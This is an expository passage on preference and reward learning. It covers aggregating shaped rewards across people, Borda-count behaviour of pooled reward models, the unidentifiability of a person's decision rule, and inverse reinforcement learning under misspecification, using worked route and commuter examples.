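An agent that acts for several people faces the same questions about their rewards. Suppose an engineer learns a separate reward for each person i, in the environment where the agent will act, and each one is off by shaping with an unknown potential Φᵢ. Adding them up gives

Σᵢ [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)] = Σᵢ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ = Σᵢ Φᵢ

Each Φᵢ is zero in terminal states, so Φ is too. The right-hand side is the true sum plus a shaping term, so it has the same best policy as the true sum. If the engineer gives each person a weight, Φ becomes the weighted sum of the potentials and the proof still works. S′-redistribution is harmless too, because changes that average to zero for each person also average to zero in total.

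We can check this with the short and long routes. Maya has the original rewards of 3 for short, 0 for the first step of long and 4 for the last. Leo gains 1 if the agent takes short and nothing otherwise. The total return is 3 + 1 = 4 for short and 3.6 for long, so the agent should take short. Now shape Maya's rewards with Φ(s₁) = 5 and Leo's with Φ(s₁) = −2. Maya's become 3, 4.5 and −1, and Leo's become 1, −1.8 and 2. The total return is still 4 for short and 2.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.6 for long.

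Rescaling one person's rewards, however, can change what the agent should do. If we halve Leo's rewards, short totals 3.5 and long still totals 3.6, so the agent should take long. In general, multiplying Leo's rewards by k makes short better only if k is above 0.6. Halving his rewards would not change what Leo would do if he were choosing for himself.

Shaping doesn't change which route has the highest total return, because it only subtracts a constant from each person's return, equal to that person's potential at the starting state. This is the case in the third row of the table, where people have separate constants and a common scale. The table also implies that shaping can mislead an agent that tries to help the worst-off person. The short route gives Maya a return of 3 and Leo 1, while the long route gives them 3.6 and 0, so the agent should choose short, where the lowest return is higher.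 If Maya's starting state has a potential of 10, her returns become −7 and −6.4. She now appears to be worse off than Leo on both routes, so the agent switches to long.

The proof also assumes the same discount factor throughout. If the engineer fitted Leo's reward with a discount factor of 0.5 but the agent discounts the summed reward at 0.9, Leo's shaping terms no longer cancel along the route, just as they didn't when a single agent's discount factor changed.

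Behaviour is little evidence of the common scale that the sum requires. If Leo always chooses optimally, he takes short whether it is worth 1 or 1/2 to him. If he is soft-optimal, his choices show how large his gain is relative to his noise. If he takes short 73 per cent of the time, his gain is 1 if his noise is as large as Maya's, but 1/2 if it is half as large. An engineer who uses the standard noise setting for both of them is therefore making an interpersonal comparison, in effect assuming that people who choose equally consistently have equally much to gain.

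Another convention gives everyone a return of 1 from their best option and 0 from their worst. This doesn't change predictions of what one person will do, if we adjust the noise to match. But it does change the sum. Maya now gains 1 from long instead of 0.6, so short and long tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice describes a moral objection to such conventions, which is that they can treat a person of modest tastes who eats cheap food as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

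### One reward model for people who disagree

Developers of language models usually pool everyone's labels and fit a single Bradley–Terry reward, rather than learning a separate reward for each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what this does when the labels depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. They prove that the fitted reward combines the different contexts by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option more points the higher they rank it, and the option with the most points wins.

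For pairwise labels, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines an answer's Borda score as the chance that a random labeller prefers it to a randomly drawn answer. In the simplest case, developers compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score. The best fit then matches every answer's predicted win rate to its observed one:

Σ_y′ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ_y′ P(y beats y′)

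where σ is the logistic function and P is the share of labellers who prefer y to y′, counting an answer's comparison with itself as one half. The right-hand side is the Borda score multiplied by the number of answers. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so answers with higher Borda scores get higher rewards.

Suppose 60 per cent of labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Against the other two answers, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The fitted reward is highest for B, even though most labellers think A is best. If the developers had left C out of the dataset, A would have come first. The order of A and B therefore depends on C, which is an irrelevant alternative in Arrow's sense and which the developers may have included without much thought. *Open Problems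 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can fail to follow the majority in this way, and that reward models inherit the failure.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that labellers may have an incentive to lie. If the 60 per cent pretended to rank C above B, B's win rate would fall to 40 per cent and A would come first.

These labels don't show how much anyone cares. If the majority gain 10 from having A instead of B and the minority lose 1, adding up utilities favours A. If the majority gain 1 and the minority lose 10, it favours B. The fitted reward puts B first in both cases.

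Noise in the labels gives some indication of how strong preferences are, but pooling distorts it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, aim to learn a population's average utility, citing Harsanyi as justification. In a version of one of their examples, 70 per cent of users gain 1 from an option and the other 30 per cent lose 4. The average is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the option is bad on balance. But users in the larger group choose it 73 per cent of the time and those in the smaller group 2 per cent, which comes to 52 per cent overall. A pooled reward model therefore gives the option a positive reward. If the smaller group lost 400 instead of 4, the overall share would still be above 51 per cent, because the rate at which the smaller group chooses the option cannot fall below zero.

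Aouad and colleagues generalise this to users whose utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. If the differences between answers follow a Gaussian distribution, the pooled estimate is proportional to a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the users who choose most consistently get the least weight. But the weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of a user's preferences, so the user's total influence levels off as those preferences get stronger. With one feature and differences of standard size, for example, a user with preferences ten times as strong as another's has a little under twice the influence. Their claim that in the limit the fit ignores the users who care most therefore seems too strong.

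The sign estimator picks the utility function that agrees with the labels on as many pairs as possible, ignoring the size of the predicted gap. It assumes that every pattern of deviation from the average utilities is as common as the opposite pattern. If two answers have the same average utility, the deviations then cancel and each answer gets half of the labels. Raising one answer's average utility raises its share above half, so the majority always favours the answer with the higher average utility. With unlimited data, the estimator therefore recovers the population's ranking by average utility. If utilities are weighted sums of features, it also recovers the average weights up to a common positive scale. The error shrinks in proportion to the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many.

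Symmetry holds in a model economists often use, where preferences follow a Gaussian distribution across people. It fails in the example of the 70 and 30 per cent groups, where the deviations from the average are +1.5 and −3.5. The sign estimator follows the 52 per cent majority there and makes the same mistake as the pooled reward model. No method could avoid such mistakes in general. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang that recovering average utility is impossible without some restriction on how people differ.

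To test the method on preferences that need not be symmetric, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers, they asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other. They then fitted a utility function to each person's probabilities and treated the average of these functions as the truth.

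| With 200,000 labels | Pooled Bradley–Terry | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | about 13% | under 8% |

The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a reward to each, even though that method uses information about which labels came from the same user. The improvement is substantial, but an angle of 41° is still large. The estimator probably still ranks most pairs correctly because many answers differ clearly in quality, so it would be hard to judge the weights from the rankings. The simulated people may also disagree less than real ones, since their probabilities of preferring an answer differed by only about 10 percentage points on average.

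Both the target and the estimates assume that everyone's noise is the same size. Aouad and colleagues give every user the same noise distribution, so a user who chooses more consistently counts as having stronger preferences. If some labellers are consistent only because they read more carefully, the average utility still gives them extra weight, and there is no way to tell from pairwise labels whether a labeller is more careful or has more at stake.

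## Choosing for someone whose decision rule is unknown

Telling a careful labeller from one with more at stake requires assuming how each chooses. Every equivalence class so far has depended on such an assumption: that the shopper buys the best affordable basket, that the gambler averages utility, or that the agent is soft-optimal with a known discount factor. Without any such assumption, the class contains every reward function.

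Suppose the commuter has a discount factor of 1/2 and walks to the office every day. An employer wants to book whichever journey is best for the commuter. The table gives four explanations of the walking, with the rewards for walking to the office, walking to the station and riding the train.

| How the commuter chooses | Rewards | Return of walking | Return of the train route | Better for the commuter |
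|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 4, −1, 8 | 4 | 3 | walking |
| Maximises the next reward only | 4, −1, 12 | 4 | 5 | train |
| Minimises the return | −4, 1, −8 | −4 | −3 | train |
| Walks whatever the rewards | any | any | any | unknown |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that turns rewards into behaviour a planner. They suppose that an observer knows the environment and the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every state, and wants to split that policy into a planner and a reward. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

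Observing the person in more environments may not help. Two discount factors were enough to determine the last reward of the long route only because both agents followed a known rule, whereas a person may plan well in one environment and badly in another.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how harmful this ignorance could be by using a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best possible. Whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. In a single choice between two options with rewards between −1 and 1, picking either option could lead to a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method guarantees less, so watching the person does not improve the helper's guarantee.

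### Does simplicity pick out the right explanation?

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't work when a person's decision rule is unknown. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it.

Applying a planner to a reward gives the policy, and a program needs only a few extra symbols to do this. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few symbols are also enough to turn a program for the policy into any of three useless pairs:

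- a planner that always follows the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises the next reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises the next reward, with the previous rewards multiplied by −1

All three are close to the minimum complexity. They argue that a sensible pair is probably much more complex, because it must specify how far the person falls short of their own aims in every state. In one experiment, reminding people of the last digits of their social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of each such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's gambles, subjects differed over which answers were rational, and some changed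 their minds after hearing an argument.

This second step is weaker than the first, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The evidence shows that a sensible pair is complex, but the step requires it to be more complex than the policy. If the brain contains something like desires and a process that acts on them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by combining the two. The useless pairs would then contain that program and be slightly longer than the sensible one. The argument may also count against relying on simplicity in physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe by putting every event into the initial conditions and having laws that do nothing, yet physicists don't give up on simplicity for that reason.

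Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't settle the sign of the reward. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The two pairs differ by a few symbols, and which is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for maximising or for minimising. A helper who chose the wrong pair would work directly against the person.

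Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting the program's running time does not penalise the planner that always follows the policy, since it takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three useless pairs, but it could still allow a useless pair that uses the first in some states and the second in the rest.

An observer could assume that people get what they want more often than its opposite, which would settle the sign. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because no observation of behaviour supports it. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives. Hardly anyone would object to the assumption that settles the sign. Choosing between the first two rows of the commuter's table is harder, because thinking that the commuter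 likes walking is just as reasonable as thinking that the commuter is short-sighted.

### Asking people, or looking inside

The employer could ask the commuter. If the commuter says, "I'd be happier on the train, but I can't face the walk to the station," most people would favour the second row. But speech is behaviour too, and with a suitable planner any statement is consistent with any preferences. To rely on the answer, the employer has to assume that the commuter is sincere and knows what would make them happier. That is often reasonable, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions.

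The process that produces the behaviour is another source of evidence. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether it had estimated the chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But a reader of the code would need to know that a variable named "cards" stands for the cards, and it is much harder to establish what activity in a brain stands for.

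### Copying behaviour and improving on it

The data in this problem show only the policy that the pair produces, so the ambiguity is harmless to a decision if and only if the decision depends on the pair only through that policy. Copying the person meets this condition, since a robot that imitates the commuter will walk under all four rows of the table. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction between imitation and learning what a person wants. An inferred reward can be false if it is only used to help reproduce the behaviour, but it has to be correct if the aim is to learn what the person wants.

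Improving on the behaviour fails the test, because the rows differ on whether the train would be better. Predicting the response to a new payment also fails, even though adding a known amount to payoffs was the safest change when the rule was known. Suppose the employer offers a payment worth 4 for each train ride, and the record of behaviour includes no such payment. The offer raises the return of the train route by 2, so the commuter in the first row switches to the train, while the commuters in the other three rows keep walking.

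Economists have the same problem with purchases. A shopper with utility xy who buys the best basket on the budget line chooses 6 apples and 3 loaves, and so does a shopper with utility −xy who buys the worst one. Both pass every consistency test, including GARP, because Afriat's theorem assumes that people buy what they like. If the shopper buys from habit, any ordering of baskets is compatible with the purchases.

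### A welfare ordering for inconsistent choosers

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define welfare in terms of choice, which avoids the question of what people really want. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if, in every situation the analyst counts as relevant, the person never chooses y when x is available. This includes situations that differ only in what they call an ancillary condition, such as the time of the choice or which option is the default.

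Suppose the shopper's utility is ln x + d ln y, where d is somewhere between 1/2 and 2 depending on a number the shopper has just seen. With 12 dollars and the original prices, the shopper buys 8 apples and 2 loaves when d is 1/2, 6 and 3 when it is 1, and 4 and 4 when it is 2. Bernheim and Rangel's ordering ranks 8 apples and 2 loaves above 10 apples and 1 loaf, because the shopper prefers them for every d in that range. But it doesn't rank 8 and 2 against 6 and 3, since the shopper sometimes chooses each when the other is affordable. In this case the ordering is the same as the Pareto rule for Maya and Leo, with one person's different values of d in place of different people. As the range of d shrinks towards 1, fewer pairs are left unranked, and the ordering approaches the standard one.

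The ordering cannot contain a cycle. If A were unambiguously chosen over B, B over C and C over A, the person could not choose anything from a set of just these three, because each option would have another unambiguously chosen over it. The proof assumes that the relevant situations include every finite set of options and that the person always chooses something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that the ordering never ranks an available option above the one the person chose in a relevant situation, and that it ranks more pairs of options than any other ordering with this property.

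The comparisons it leaves undecided are often the ones people argue about. Someone may plan the day before to choose y, then choose x when the time comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation is further away, while others would trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. Or a customer may choose strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buy nothing when there are thirty. Buying strawberry jam and buying nothing then both count as possible best choices from the thirty.

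An analyst can settle more of these comparisons by excluding some choices as irrelevant, for instance because the person was confused, but the choices themselves can't justify the exclusion. Without it, a consistent habit can't count as a mistake. If the commuter walks every day, walking is better than the train by definition, even if the commuter is short-sighted. The ordering depends only on behaviour, so an analyst can construct it without knowing how the commuter plans, but the employer can't use it to justify booking the train.

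### When only the discount factor is unknown

An economist may be willing to assume soft-optimal choice but not know how much the person cares about the future. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) reports Magnac and Thesmar's proof that, for every discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, some payoffs fit the choice data perfectly. Researchers therefore often fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95. Estimates from other studies are not much help in choosing it, because they vary a lot between populations and kinds of choice.

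In all three rows below, the long route is worth 0.6 more than the short one, so all three fit the agent's behaviour.

| Discount factor | Short | First step of long | Last step | Chance of long now | After adding 1 to the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 65% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.6 | 4 | 65% | 75% |
| 0 | 3 | 3.6 | 4 | 65% | 65% |

The last column also shows what evidence would help. If the last payoff rises by a known amount of 1 and the immediate payoffs stay the same, any change in behaviour must come from concern for the future. A rise from 65 to 82 per cent increases the logarithm of the odds by 0.9, which is the discount factor. Economists look for natural versions of this experiment. Chevalier and Goolsbee, for example, studied textbook demand, assuming that the expected resale price affects a student's future payoff but not the payoff from having the book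 now.

Abbring and Daljord prove that such an assumption doesn't always give a single answer, contrary to what many applied researchers believe. Suppose a change adds 5 to the payoff one step after an action and subtracts 5 from the payoff two steps after it. The action's value rises by 5γ − 5γ², where γ is the discount factor. If the observed rise is 0.8, γ could be either 0.2 or 0.8. In general, if we exclude values very close to 1, the assumption narrows the discount factor to a finite set. The answer is unique in some common problems, including renewal problems such as replacing a bus engine. These results require knowing the payoff of one action, at least up to a constant, so economists who use them usually set that payoff to zero.

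Magnac and Thesmar gave a condition that always yields a single discount factor. It requires two states with the same "current value", a quantity that despite its name includes some future payoffs. Abbring and Daljord think this condition is hard to interpret or check, and point out that researchers often cite the result as though it covered the simpler assumption about immediate payoffs. In *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schiraldi and Levy find that if payoffs or available options also depend on the past, the data can identify both time preferences and payoffs under mild conditions, without a normalisation across states.

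### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

Most engineers assume some rule for how people choose, and the assumption is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes are harmless. Suppose the engineer assumes a rule f but the person follows a rule g. If the true reward is R, the engineer observes g(R) and finds a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). The mistake is harmless if R′ always has the same best policies as R or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies the same way.

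An engineer who assumes that people always choose optimally will misread any mistake as an optimal choice. If the person takes the better route 65 per cent of the time, this engineer sees both routes in use and concludes that they are equally good. Assuming soft-optimal choice is safer. The table covers the version in which the person evaluates each action as if all later choices will be optimal.

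| What the engineer gets wrong | Best policies still correct? | Ranking of all policies still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise setting | yes | yes |
| Form of the noise, if the best actions are still the most frequent | yes | not always |
| Discount factor | not always | not always |
| Transition dynamics | not always | not always |

A wrong noise setting only rescales the reward, which matters when adding up several people's rewards but not when choosing for one person. A wrong noise setting is also acceptable in the other version of soft-optimal choice, in which people allow for their own later randomness. By the stricter standard, no other kind of mistake is acceptable in either version.

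Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9 but the engineer assumes 0.89. The engineer accepts any rewards for which y + 0.89z − x = 0.6, where x, y and z are again the rewards for short, long and the last step. At the correct discount factor, those rewards make long better by 0.6 + 0.01z, so short is better if z is below −60. The agent's behaviour does not rule out such a value.

Mistakes about the dynamics can reverse a reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid without slipping, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalises it. An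 engineer who is wrong about whether the person's grid is slippery may learn one of these rewards when the person's true reward is the other.

In their 2023 article, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or model of the dynamics would lead to a similar ranking of policies. The 2024 article tests this with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The result for the discount factor assumes that actions affect what happens next. A guarantee of 0.5 is very weak, because almost any two rewards are about that far apart.

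Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. A soft-optimal agent takes long 50.02 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.001, and 49.98 per cent of the time if it is worse by 0.001. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, but an observer could easily confuse them. Excluding rewards close to zero doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can make every step reward large while the difference between the routes stays tiny.

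These are worst cases, and the discount factor example suggests how much they depend on extreme rewards. If the engineer knows that z lies between −10 and 10, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 leaves long better by 0.5 to 0.7, so the mistake is harmless. Assuming 0.5 would leave the difference anywhere between −3.4 and 4.6. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward is within the limits. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but these shrink as the model improves.
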